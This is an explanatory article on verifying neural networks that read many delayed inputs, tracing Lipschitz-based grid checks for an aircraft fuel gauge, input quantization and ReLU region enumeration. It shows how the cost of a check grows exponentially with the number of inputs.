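# Verification of neural networks with many delayed inputs

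## Networks that read past values, and what it means to verify them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets from examples. Verifying a trained network means establishing that its output meets some requirement over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. Engineers need this where a wrong output can do harm, as in an aircraft fuel gauge or a controller that keeps a machine stable. Many such networks read past values of a signal along with the present one, and each past value is another input. The most direct check tests points spread evenly over all possible inputs, and the number of points required grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

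### From one signal to many inputs

In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction from the inputs to the output, and the network keeps nothing in memory between one calculation and the next. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a United States patent of 2002, writes the common one-layer version as a single formula:

f(x) = W₂ γ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

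Here x is the list of n inputs. The matrix W₁ and the list b₁ turn it into p weighted sums, one for each hidden neuron. The activation function γ, typically an S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, squashes each sum into a limited range, and W₂ and b₂ combine the results into one output. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ contain np + 2p + 1 numbers in total, and once these are fixed, the same x always gives the same f(x).

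A function like this has no memory, so a designer who wants it to use past readings has to supply them as inputs. The usual device is a tapped delay line, a queue of recent readings. At each time step the newest reading enters, the others move back one place and the oldest drops out. *Linear Networks with Delays* (2005), a page of the Neural Network Toolbox software manual, defines the line so that d delays turn one signal into a list of d + 1 numbers. These numbers are the network's inputs, and the list it reads at one moment is its window, or history.

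A time-delay neural network is a feedforward network with a tapped delay line at its input. MathWorks' *Design Time Series Time-Delay Neural Networks* presents a small one, with ten hidden neurons, that predicts the intensity of a chaotic laser from the previous eight readings. The window excludes the present reading, which is the target, so it has eight entries instead of nine. By Zakrzewski's count, 101 parameters define the function. The network's root-mean-square error was 0.97, against 21.1 for a linear filter that read the same eight values. The delay line has no feedback and nothing to train. It holds all the network's memory, and the function that reads it is static, so methods for static networks apply.

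For m signals with d delays each, the number of inputs is

n = m(d + 1).

One signal with 4 delays gives 5 inputs, two signals give 10 and four give 20. The count is the same in *Data-driven Methods for Delay Differential Equations* (2025), where training sets the lengths of the delays as well as the weights. Changing those lengths changes when the signals are sampled, but not the number of inputs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide an engineering example in *Toward Reliable Railway-Bogie Response Prediction Using Multifidelity TDNN and Physics-Informed Residual Learning*. Their time-delay network takes as inputs the simulated displacement at four places on a bogie, the wheeled frame under a railway car, over a window of W time steps, plus the running speed. That makes 4W + 1 inputs, so a window of 50 steps would give 201.

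The number of inputs, n, also depends on the sampling rate. A designer usually wants to cover a certain span of time, and the sampling rate determines how many delays that takes. At 10 readings a second, 4 delays cover 0.4 seconds. At 20 readings a second, the same span takes 8 delays, which raises the number of inputs from 5 to 9 for one signal and from 20 to 36 for four. Doubling the sampling rate over a fixed span therefore roughly doubles n.

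Some models also take in past outputs. Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, treat the nonlinear autoregressive-moving average (NARMA) model, which predicts the next state of a system from its recent states and recent control inputs:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), …, x(k−d_x), u(k), …, u(k−d_u))

Here x stands for the n_x quantities that the model predicts, which serve as its outputs, and u for the n_u control inputs. Stacking everything the network reads into one list gives

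n = n_x(d_x + 1) + n_u(d_u + 1).

A model with two outputs and one control input, and three delays on each, therefore has 12 inputs. The NARX model (nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous inputs) has the same structure. *Computational Capabilities of Recurrent NARX Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, Horne and Giles, 1997) describes a version that reads two tapped delay lines, one for past inputs and one for past outputs. A recurrent network, by contrast, stores a state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step and reads at the next, so an input can influence the output long after any fixed window would have dropped it.

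The last two types differ less than they seem to, because Siegelmann and her co-authors proved that a NARX network of finite size can simulate a fully connected recurrent network with only a proportional slowdown, and hence can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. For verification, the important distinction is whether outputs return as inputs. If they do not, a proof about one evaluation of f covers every moment at which the window lies within the tested range. If they do, an error at one step enters the window for the next, and the proof has to follow sets of possible histories forward in time.

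### Why designers want long windows

The simplest reason to read past values is to reduce noise. If each reading carries an independent random error of the same typical size, the average of 16 readings has a typical error one quarter as large as that of a single reading. Ordinary digital filters reduce noise in a similar way, but with unequal weights. A time-delay network can act as a nonlinear filter, combining the readings in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

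The other reason is that a single reading may not contain enough information. For example, calculating an object's average speed takes two positions a known time apart. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) study networks for two industrial tasks, estimating the charge left in a lithium-ion battery and the working life left in a turbine engine. Both kinds of network use series of sensor readings, and no sensor could measure the engine's remaining life directly.

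The window length needed depends on the system behind the sensor. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) reviews a classical theorem by Floris Takens that gives a sufficient number of readings for systems without noise. If the hidden state moves on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension q, and the sensor reports one number that depends on the state, then 2q + 1 equally spaced readings are enough to identify the state, barring exceptional cases. For q = 3, that means seven readings, or six delays. Later work has tightened this number, but it still applies only to perfect measurements, and a designer with a noisy sensor will usually want more readings.

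Research on forecasting and control relies on the same idea. *SKOLR* (2025), on time-series forecasting, stacks the last L measurements because one may not be enough to recover the state. *Koopman meets input-output data* (2026) stacks control inputs as well as outputs, and gives the conditions under which the stacked list can replace a state that can't be measured. The derivation in *SLiDE* (2026) also requires a large enough window.

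For some systems, no window of past values is large enough to determine the internal state. Siegelmann and her co-authors describe two small machines. In one, the last two inputs and the last output always determine the internal state. The other can receive an endless run of ones and return an endless run of zeros while an observer still cannot tell which state it is in. A designer working from data will often not know which kind of system they have, and the natural response to a disappointing network is to lengthen the window and train again. Lee and colleagues point out that a short window can omit relevant history, whereas a longer one adds inputs and needs more training data. A longer window also makes the network harder to verify, which may not become apparent until somebody has to certify it.

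### What a check has to establish

MathWorks warns that training the same network repeatedly on the same problem can produce different weights each time, because the starting weights and the division of the data differ, and recommends retraining several times. This has given neural networks a reputation for unpredictability, which Zakrzewski thinks comes from confusing training with operation. Once the weights are fixed, the formula for f is complete, and a verifier can evaluate it at any input and calculate with its weights without knowing how training produced them. Zakrzewski compares the network to a look-up table, a stored grid of values that aircraft software has long used for the same purpose, and argues that certifying a network should be no harder than certifying a table.

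The argument does not apply to networks that keep learning in service. Their weights change during operation, so the same input can later give a different output, and a proof about the network before a change does not carry over to the network after it. Work on aviation standards has so far kept to the easier case of fixed weights. The first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, which described the standard while it was still in development. A 2024 NASA report on the evidence needed to certify machine learning components likewise concentrated on static feedforward networks trained offline.

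A verifier then needs a property, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. Zakrzewski uses two. The first requires the output to stay within bounds, M_lo ≤ f(x) ≤ M_up, for every admissible x. For a fuel gauge, this could rule out a negative quantity or more fuel than the tank can hold, but not a plausible wrong reading. The second property covers such readings by bounding the error f(x) − φ(x), where φ is a reference function that supplies the correct answer. In practice φ comes from a simulation or a table, so the proof's value depends on how accurate that model is. If the simulated tank has the wrong shape, a network can match the simulation perfectly and still misreport the fuel.

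The admissible set is the set of inputs x for which the property must hold. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each of the n inputs. Software can enforce these limits by moving any reading outside them to a nearby point inside, as look-up tables already do.

The box is an awkward choice for delayed inputs because it limits each entry of the window separately. It therefore includes histories in which a signal jumps between its minimum and maximum at every time step, which no fuel tank or train could produce. A proof over the whole box must cover these histories too, and an otherwise adequate network may fail only on them. One remedy, used in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026), is to admit only histories that the system can reach from a given set of starting conditions.

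Another approach is to verify a weaker property. Pal and colleagues distinguish global properties, which must hold over the entire input space, from local ones, which concern particular inputs. A typical local property is robustness around one recorded window, which means that if no reading changes by more than a set amount, the output must not change by more than another set amount. The admissible set is a small box around a history that occurred. It still has n dimensions, and the proof does not extend to histories outside it.

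Verification methods also differ in how much a successful check guarantees. A successful deterministic check proves that the failure set, the set of admissible inputs that violate the property, is empty. If the check does not succeed, the network may violate the property, or the calculation may have been too coarse. Zakrzewski's method tightens coarse bounds by repeating the calculation with a finer division of the box.

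A statistical check draws inputs at random and passes the network if none of them violates the property. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, describes the guarantee using an accuracy ε and a confidence parameter δ. If the true probability of failure were ε or more, the network would pass with probability at most δ. This does not give the probability that the network is sound, which would require an assumption about how likely faults were before the test. A network that passes may also still have failures, because the random inputs can all miss a small failure region.

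For windows of past values, the probability of failure also depends heavily on how the verifier draws the inputs. Drawing each entry independently and uniformly from the box produces mostly jagged sequences, while a real sensor on a slow process produces mostly smooth ones. A network could fail on a large share of the smooth sequences and still have a tiny failure probability under the uniform draw, because smooth sequences make up so little of the box.

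## An aircraft fuel gauge: checking every cell of a grid

An aircraft fuel tank has an irregular shape and tilts with the aircraft, so a single level sensor cannot measure the quantity of fuel. The gauge calculates the quantity from several measurements and a model of the tank's geometry, traditionally stored in software as a look-up table. In one version, the table gives the amount of fuel for three coefficients that describe the plane of the fuel surface. Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision wanted to replace such tables with neural networks. His patent, filed in 1999, describes how to prove how closely a network matches the table over the full range of allowed inputs.

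Networks are attractive here because they are small. A table with 50 values on each of three axes stores 125,000 entries, while a network with three inputs and 30 hidden neurons has 151 parameters. But a table's output is easier to bound. The software interpolates between entries by taking a weighted average of the values at the 2ⁿ corners of the surrounding cell, where n is the number of inputs. This average never lies outside the range of those values, so the table's largest and smallest entries limit the output everywhere.

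A network's weights give only a crude limit on its output. If the hidden neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, each one stays between −1 and 1, so the output cannot differ from b₂ by more than the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Zakrzewski warns that such limits may be much too wide, because they hold for all inputs, not just those in the box.

### From test points to the whole box

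His method divides the box into cells with a regular grid, evaluates the network at the grid points and limits how far the output can move between them. The limit comes from the Lipschitz constant K, a number such that

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖

for any two inputs v and z, where ‖v − z‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The patent gives several formulas for K. The one that usually produced the lowest values in simulation trials works neuron by neuron:

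K = s (|a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |a_p|‖w_p‖)

Here ‖w_k‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of neuron k's input weights, a_k is its output weight, and s is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. If the input moves a distance d, the weighted sum inside neuron k changes by at most ‖w_k‖d. The activation function multiplies that change by at most s, and the output weight multiplies it by |a_k|. Adding these bounds over all the neurons shows that the network's output changes by at most Kd.

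A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through:

f(x) = 2 tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 3 tanh(0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂)

The input weights have lengths 1 and 0.5, so K = 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Another formula, the product of the norms of the two weight matrices, gives 3.65, but it needs an eigenvalue calculation, and the routine for that might itself need certification. A version of this formula that uses only elementary arithmetic gives 4.03. All three are valid upper limits, so a verifier can use the smallest.

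The simplest way to use K is to test the centre of each cell. In a cubical cell with side h, the points farthest from the centre are the corners, at a distance of h√n/2. The output anywhere in the cell therefore differs from the output at the centre by at most

K·h·√n/2.

Suppose both inputs of the example range from 0 to 1. With h = 0.05 there are 400 cells, and the margin is 3.5 × 0.05 × √2/2 = 0.124. The outputs at the 400 centres run from 0.077 to 2.417, which proves that the output lies between −0.046 and 2.541 everywhere in the box. The true range is 0 to 2.468.

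This evidence is not enough to rule out outputs below −0.01, even though the network never produces them. Reducing h to 0.01 cuts the margin to one-fifth, or 0.025, and narrows the proved range to −0.009 to 2.483, which does rule them out. This takes 10,000 evaluations, 25 times as many. The check can prove a requirement only if the network meets it with some slack, so no grid would prove the stricter requirement f(x) ≥ 0. That requirement is also true, but the output reaches exactly 0 at one corner of the box, and K overstates the slope there.

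Zakrzewski's own procedure tests the corners of the cells. Each corner value limits the output elsewhere in the cell, and averaging the 2ⁿ limits gives

ȳ − K·D ≤ f(x) ≤ ȳ + K·D,

where ȳ is the average output at the corners and D is the greatest average distance that a point in the cell can have from them. With a single input, the cell is an interval with two tested ends. The graph of f must stay inside a cone that opens from each end, and the bounds are the highest and lowest points of the area where the two cones overlap. For a square cell D is 0.85h, against 0.71h for a test at the centre, so the corners give a slightly wider margin. Their advantage is that they can coincide with the entries of the table that the network is to replace.

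The software repeats the calculation for every cell, then takes the highest upper limit and the lowest lower limit as the bounds for the whole box. The verifier can tighten these bounds by refining the grid or by calculating a separate K for each cell. Within a small cell most neurons are far from their steepest slope, so a local K is usually lower, but calculating one for every cell takes more computation.

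### Comparing the network with the table

To show that the gauge is accurate, the verifier must bound the error e(x) = f(x) − φ(x), where the reference function φ is now the table. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, calculated the error at every grid point and used the maximal growth rates of both functions to bound it between the points. The simplest version adds the Lipschitz constants of the two functions. This allows for the network rising and the table falling at their maximal rates at the same time, whereas a well-trained network rises and falls with the table.

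The patent's tighter bound also uses gradients. At each corner of a cell, the software subtracts the table's gradient, the list of its slopes along the n axes, from the network's. The result is the gradient of the error. Along a straight line of length d from that corner into the cell, the error can rise by at most its initial slope times d, plus ½K′d², where K′ limits how fast the slope itself can change. Averaging over the corners gives an upper limit on the error in the cell:

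ē + G·D + ½(K′_f + K′_φ)·D₂

Here, ē is the average error at the corners, and G is the steepest rise of the error from any corner into the cell. D₂ is the greatest average squared distance from the corners, and K′_f and K′_φ are the Lipschitz constants of the network's and the table's gradients. The lower limit has the same form, with the steepest fall in place of G and a minus sign before the last term. Because the table's gradient jumps wherever the interpolation switches to a new set of entries, the software calculates K′_φ separately inside each cell.

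The gradient bound can give a much smaller margin than adding the two Lipschitz constants. For the example network, the patent's formula gives K′_f = 2.12. Suppose the network replaces a table that is equally steep and equally curved, and the error never rises faster than 0.1 from any corner into its cell. With h = 0.05, adding the Lipschitz constants gives a margin of 7 × 0.0427, or about 0.30, while the gradient bound gives 0.0043 + 0.0053, or about 0.01. To get a margin of 0.01 from the Lipschitz constants, the verifier would need a spacing about 30 times finer, which means about 900 times as many points with two inputs and more with three.

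Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the Lipschitz approach to polynomial networks. These networks replace tables in flight control and use polynomials instead of S-shaped curves. A polynomial of degree two or more gets steeper without limit as its input grows, so it has a usable K only because the box limits the inputs. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying a software tool based on these methods for use on flight control networks.

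### A grid over the tank's state

A network that replaces a table is convenient to verify because its inputs can vary independently within a box and the table gives the right answer for each combination. Neither is true of a network that estimates the fuel directly from sensors. Readings from two pressure sensors in the same tank tend to rise and fall together, so a box of sensor readings would consist largely of combinations that never occur. Because of noise, slightly different amounts of fuel can also produce the same readings, which makes the best estimate hard to determine.

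Zakrzewski avoids both difficulties by laying the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of the sensor readings. In his example the state x has five components: two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface above a reference point, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. The network reads m sensors, which may measure pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasonic pulses. A simulation computes both the readings ψ(x) that noiseless sensors would give in state x and the true fuel quantity φ(x). At each grid point the software simulates the readings, feeds them to the network and compares the network's estimate with φ(x).

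The simulated sensors and the network together form a single function,

F(x) = f(ψ(x)),

whose inputs are the n state variables. As Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, explains, this turns the problem back into comparing a function with a look-up table over a box. The Lipschitz constant of F is at most K_f·K_ψ, because a change in the state changes the readings by at most K_ψ times as much, and the network multiplies that by at most K_f. The number of sensors does not affect the size of the grid. Twenty test values for each of five state variables make 3.2 million points, whether the tank has six sensors or sixty.

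Real readings also contain noise, which the method bounds separately. If ζ is the list of the sensors' errors, the error of the estimate splits into two parts:

f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x) = [f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))] + [F(x) − φ(x)]

The grid bounds the second bracket. The first is at most K_f·ζ_max, where ζ_max is the greatest length ζ can have, given a lower and an upper limit on each sensor's error. The software widens the bounds by this amount on both sides, and refining the grid does not reduce it.

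Because this analysis assumes the worst case, its error bound does not reflect much of the benefit of redundant sensors. Suppose a network averages m readings, each with an error of at most b. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/√m and ζ_max is b√m, so the noise term is b, the same as for one sensor. In flight, independent errors would mostly cancel, but the proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign. The same is true of errors in past readings. A longer window may average out noise and make the gauge more accurate, but it will not improve the bound on the gauge's worst error.

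### What the guarantee depends on

For one fuel-gauging application, Zakrzewski puts the typical grid at 10⁶ to 10⁷ test points. If the network and the reference model together take a microsecond per point, which he considers optimistic, checking ten million points takes ten seconds. At a millisecond per point, it takes nearly three hours. Both times are practical for a proof that covers every state in the box, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables on the grid.

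The proof is about a simulated tank and applies to a real one only under certain conditions. One condition is that the true state lies inside the box. The software can clip the inputs of a table, but it can't clip a state that it knows only through sensor readings, so someone has to establish that the tank will stay within the assumed ranges of attitude, temperature and acceleration.

Another condition is that the real readings stay within the noise limits around ψ(x). If the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, the verifier can widen those limits to cover the discrepancy, but this makes the noise term larger. Zakrzewski accepts that certifying the network may then mean certifying the simulation and the physical sensors as well. He also assumes exact arithmetic and leaves rounding errors in the verification software to the certification stage, where he does not expect them to be a major issue.

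A harder problem arises when the aircraft manoeuvres. *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, a patent on a later type of gauge, notes that during transients such as changes of attitude, readings from a single instant do not uniquely determine the state of the tank. If two states with different amounts of fuel produce the same readings, a network that uses only current readings cannot be right about both. The later gauge therefore uses a time-delay network. A simulation that leaves out such motion will not reveal the problem, however fine the grid.

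Some designers have recorded data but no simulation. In *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) bound the error cell by cell for networks that learn a system's equations of motion from measurements. For each cell, their algorithm takes the network's error at a recorded point in or near the cell and adds (K + γ) times the distance from that point to the farthest corner. K is an upper limit on the growth rate of the real system, and γ is the limit for the network. They construct the network so that training cannot raise γ above a chosen value.

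On a simulated linear system with two state variables, their network had γ = 2.01 and an average error bound of 0.64 with cells 0.1 wide. Ordinary networks trained on the same data predicted the test data almost equally well, but had an average Lipschitz bound of 18.9 and an average error bound of 2.79. Networks of similar accuracy can thus have provable error bounds that differ more than fourfold. Halving the cell width lowered the first network's average error bound only from 0.64 to 0.51, because a finer grid adds no data.

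The weak point is K, which Wei and colleagues estimate from differences between recorded points, assuming the points are dense enough. Their algorithm also treats noisy measurements as correct. If the real system changes faster than the estimate somewhere between the points, the error there can exceed the bound. Zakrzewski avoids this problem because he derives his constants from the network's weights and the table's entries.

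### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of the network that moves each input to the nearest value on a fixed list. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, and a program can try them all. The answer is exact for the rounding step and network together, and the method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or bounds on the output between grid points.

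Jia and Rinard's example, like the fuel gauge, started as a look-up table. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Earlier researchers had compressed its two-gigabyte table into 45 small networks, which became a standard benchmark for verification programs. Jia and Rinard could not get the original training data for regulatory reasons, so they generated a table with a modified open-source version of the system and trained two networks on it. The five inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds, with 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 possible values respectively, which makes 860,672 combinations.

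Evaluating all the combinations took 0.384 seconds for the smaller network, which has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 0.866 seconds for the larger one, which has seven layers of 100. Checking any number of properties takes little longer, because the program can test them all on the same outputs. Checking one benchmark property, which concerned only 60 of the combinations, took 0.002 seconds on either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 0.6 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger, but it had a harder task because it has to cover the continuous range of inputs that rounding removes.

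Enumeration can also run on the software and hardware that the aircraft will use. The result then includes the effects of inexact arithmetic, which Zakrzewski left for later.

A proof of accuracy, however, must still cover the states between the points. A fuel gauge with rounded inputs would report the same quantity for every state in a cell while the true quantity varied across it, so the proof would have to bound that variation using the growth rate of the reference function. For collision avoidance, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice.

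They recommend the method only where there are few enough combinations to enumerate. They also note that a designer can avoid listing every combination by rounding strongly correlated inputs together. Successive readings of a slow sensor are strongly correlated. With 41 levels per reading, a window of five readings has about 116 million combinations. If the rounded reading can move by at most one level between samples, no more than 3,321 remain, provided that the software corrects any window that breaks this rule. Even then, each further delay can triple the number.

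## A filter with many delays: how the grid outgrows the computer

The grid for the fuel gauge had five axes, one for each variable in the tank's state. A time-delay network that reads its sensors directly needs one for every entry in its window. In the 2004 patent application on random testing, Zakrzewski therefore considers the grid practical only for very few delays on a few signals. It does not suit nonlinear finite impulse response filters with many delays. Like time-delay networks, these filters compute each output from a fixed number of recent readings.

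### The number of test points

If the verifier divides the range of each of the network's n inputs into N equal intervals, the box has Nⁿ cells with (N + 1)ⁿ distinct corners. Zakrzewski's example uses N = 20, which he calls rather coarse, and so needs 21ⁿ test points. He assumes that evaluating the network and the reference function takes 100 cycles of a 2 GHz processor, which allows 20 million evaluations a second. The last column of the table assumes 10¹² evaluations a second, 50,000 times as many.

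| Inputs | Example | Test points | Time at 20 million a second | Time at 10¹² a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | one signal, 4 delays | 4.08×10⁶ | 0.2 seconds | 4 microseconds |
| 8 | the laser predictor | 3.78×10¹⁰ | 32 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | two signals, 4 delays | 1.67×10¹³ | just under 10 days | 17 seconds |
| 15 | three signals, 4 delays | 6.81×10¹⁹ | 108,000 years | 2.2 years |
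| 20 | four signals, 4 delays | 2.78×10²⁶ | over 400 billion years | 9 million years |

Each additional input multiplies the number of points by 21. A computer 50,000 times as fast can therefore handle three more inputs in the same time, but not four, since 21³ is 9,261 and 21⁴ is 194,481. That is not enough to add one more delay to each signal in a four-signal filter, which would take four more inputs.

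A larger network would probably not reach even the slower rate. With 20 inputs and 30 hidden neurons, each evaluation requires 600 multiplications for the input weights alone, which would be hard to fit into 100 cycles. At 10¹² evaluations a second, the same network would need more than 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the capacity of a small cluster of graphics processors. A thousand such clusters would take about 9,000 years to finish the grid for 20 inputs.

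A seemingly small design change can make verification take much longer. Doubling the sampling rate of a one-signal filter over a fixed time span raises the number of inputs from 5 to 9 and the time for the check from a fifth of a second to 11 hours. For the railway-bogie network with 201 inputs, testing only the lowest and highest values of each input would take 2²⁰¹ points, or about 3×10⁶⁰.

### A longer window needs a finer grid

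These figures understate the problem, because a grid with 20 intervals per axis gives a weaker guarantee as n increases. Within a cell, the output can differ from its value at the centre by up to K·h·√n/2. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the spacing h is 1/N. For K = 1 and N = 20, this margin is 0.056 with 5 inputs and 0.112 with 20.

Let η be the largest margin that the verifier can accept, which is the slack with which the network meets its requirement. Keeping the margin within η requires

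N ≥ K√n/(2η).

With K = 1 and η = 0.05, this gives 20 intervals per axis for n = 4 and 40 for n = 16. The grid has 1.6×10⁵ cells for n = 4 and 4.3×10²⁵ for n = 16. If N had stayed at 20, the grid for n = 16 would have had 6.6×10²⁰ cells, so the finer spacing alone multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A network with 10 inputs needs 32 intervals per axis at this tolerance, which increases the running time from the ten days in the table to about 1.8 years.

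Testing the corners of the cells, as Zakrzewski does, leads to the same growth. For large n the average distance D is close to h√(n/2), about 1.4 times the distance from the centre of a cell to a corner. His procedure also averages 2ⁿ limits in every cell, or more than a million for 20 inputs.

The factor √n comes from measuring straight-line distance, and other distance measures give different factors. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) calculates how far a point can be from the nearest grid point under several measures. If distance is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, the maximum is hn/2. If it is the largest change in any single input, the maximum is h/2, regardless of n.

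Measuring distance by the largest single change does not always avoid the need for a finer grid, because K depends on the measure too. A network that adds up its inputs and divides by √n has K = 1 for straight-line distance and K = √n for the largest single change, so the required N is the same either way. A network that averages its inputs is easier, because its K for the largest single change is 1 for any window, and a tolerance of 0.05 always takes 10 intervals per axis. Even so, 20 inputs make 10²⁰ cells, which would take about 160,000 years to check at 20 million evaluations a second. Wu and colleagues applied their grid to image classifiers, which have far too many inputs for a complete search, so they used game-playing algorithms to explore parts of the grid, gradually raising a lower bound and reducing an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

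The gradient-based bound, which worked well for the fuel gauge, permits a coarser grid because its curvature term shrinks as h² instead of h. In the best case, the error has zero slope at every corner and only that term remains. If the Lipschitz constants of the two gradients add up to 1, the margin is then nh²/4. For 16 inputs and a tolerance of 0.05, this takes 9 intervals per axis instead of 40, which reduces the number of cells from 4.3×10²⁵ to 1.9×10¹⁵. Checking them at 20 million a second would take about three years, and the number of cells still grows exponentially with n. Zakrzewski finds the same pattern in numerical integration, where halving the error of a simple grid method multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ. More accurate integration rules reduce this factor, but it remains exponential in n.

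### Any set of tests has to cover the box

A better arrangement than a regular grid might need fewer tests, but there is a limit to how far any deterministic method that relies only on the test results and K can reduce the number.

Suppose the output must not exceed M, and the network returns M − η for every input, so it meets the requirement with slack η. If some point z lies at a distance r > η/K from the nearest test, a different function could equal M − η at every test and rise towards z with slope K, reaching M − η + Kr, which is more than M. This function also has Lipschitz constant K, so the method cannot distinguish it from the network. If the method passes the network, it would also pass this function, which violates the requirement. A valid proof therefore needs tests so close together that balls of radius η/K around them cover the whole box.

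The volume of these balls gives a minimum number of tests. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has volume V_n·rⁿ, where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering a box of volume 1 takes at least

(K/η)ⁿ/V_n

tests. For K = 1, η = 0.05 and n = 16, V_n is 0.235 and the minimum is 2.8×10²¹. At 20 million a second, that would take more than four million years. The minimum is about 15,000 times smaller than the number of cells in the grid, but this is only the difference between 22 and 40 intervals per axis. For large n, no arrangement can reduce the number of intervals per axis by much more than half.

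Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study the related problem of finding the maximum of an unknown function and certifying how close the answer is. For a constant function, one evaluation finds the maximum, but certifying it to within η takes about (K/η)ⁿ evaluations, because with far fewer, a gap between them could hide a bump higher than η. Choosing each evaluation based on earlier results does not help, since the results are all the same.

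For other functions it can help a great deal. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, the number of evaluations needed is proportional to

∫ dx/(f_max − f(x) + η)ⁿ,

where f_max is the maximum and the integral runs over the box. Regions where the output is far below its maximum contribute little. The algorithm that achieves this keeps a list of cells and calculates an upper limit for each from K and the value at a test point inside it. It then splits the cell with the highest limit and repeats. In a region where the slack is 0.5 instead of 0.05, each test rules out violations in a ball with 10 times the radius and 10ⁿ times the volume.

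This would be useful for proving that a fuel reading never exceeds the capacity of the tank, because most readings are far below it. It is much less useful for proving accuracy, because the error of a well-trained network is close to zero everywhere. The slack is therefore nearly the same throughout the box, as it is for a constant function, so a better network is no easier to certify by this measure.

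The minimum applies when K is larger than the function's true Lipschitz constant, and it weakens as the two approach each other. Bachoc and colleagues give an extreme example, a cone-shaped function on a ball, with K equal to its exact slope. Testing the centre and one point on the edge is then enough to certify the maximum. A verifier is unlikely to have such an accurate K for the error of a network. The simplest valid K is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the reference function, whereas the true constant of the error may be close to zero.

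### Using the weights instead of test results

The verifier of a trained network can use its weights as well as test results and K, and for some networks the weights make an exact check possible. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a neuron that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, each neuron switches on at a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. These boundaries divide the box into regions, and the network is linear inside each one. A linear program, a standard optimization calculation, finds the exact maximum in a region, so the verifier needs no allowance for what happens between test points.

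Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, analyse how long this takes. For a network with n inputs, p hidden neurons and one output, the running time is at most proportional to

n²·pⁿ⁺²/n!

times the cost of one linear program. For a fixed number of inputs this is a polynomial in p, so verification does not become exponentially harder as the network gets wider. But n is in the exponent. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the expression by 128 with 5 inputs and by about 4 million with 20.

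The number of regions shows where the method helps. In n dimensions, p boundaries create at most C(p,0) + C(p,1) + … + C(p,n) regions, where C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the p boundaries.

| Inputs | Grid points with N = 20 | Most regions with 30 neurons | Most regions with 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08×10⁶ | 1.7×10⁵ | 7.9×10⁷ |
| 10 | 1.67×10¹³ | 5.3×10⁷ | 1.9×10¹³ |
| 20 | 2.78×10²⁶ | 1.05×10⁹ | 7.1×10²⁰ |

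If a linear program takes a millisecond, checking the network with 20 inputs and 30 neurons takes at most 12 days, compared with over 400 billion years for the grid. The number of regions levels off because 30 neurons have only 2³⁰ combinations of on and off. For a small filter, then, using the weights can make an impossible check feasible. With 100 neurons and 20 inputs, the same calculation could take more than 20 billion years. This method also doesn't work for networks with S-shaped activation functions, because they have no linear regions.

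Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. They point out that such a network can be easy to verify relative to its size only because it is large. In some deep networks, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a lattice network that computes the same function would have to be exponentially larger.

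A cleverer algorithm might avoid listing the regions. However, earlier work had shown that verification can encode 3-SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions. The encoding uses one network input for each choice, so a verification method that was fast for any number of inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This left open the possibility of a running time such as 2ⁿ·p³, where the exponential part depends on the number of inputs n but not on the number of neurons p. With 20 inputs and 100 neurons, that would be about 10¹² steps, which is easily feasible.

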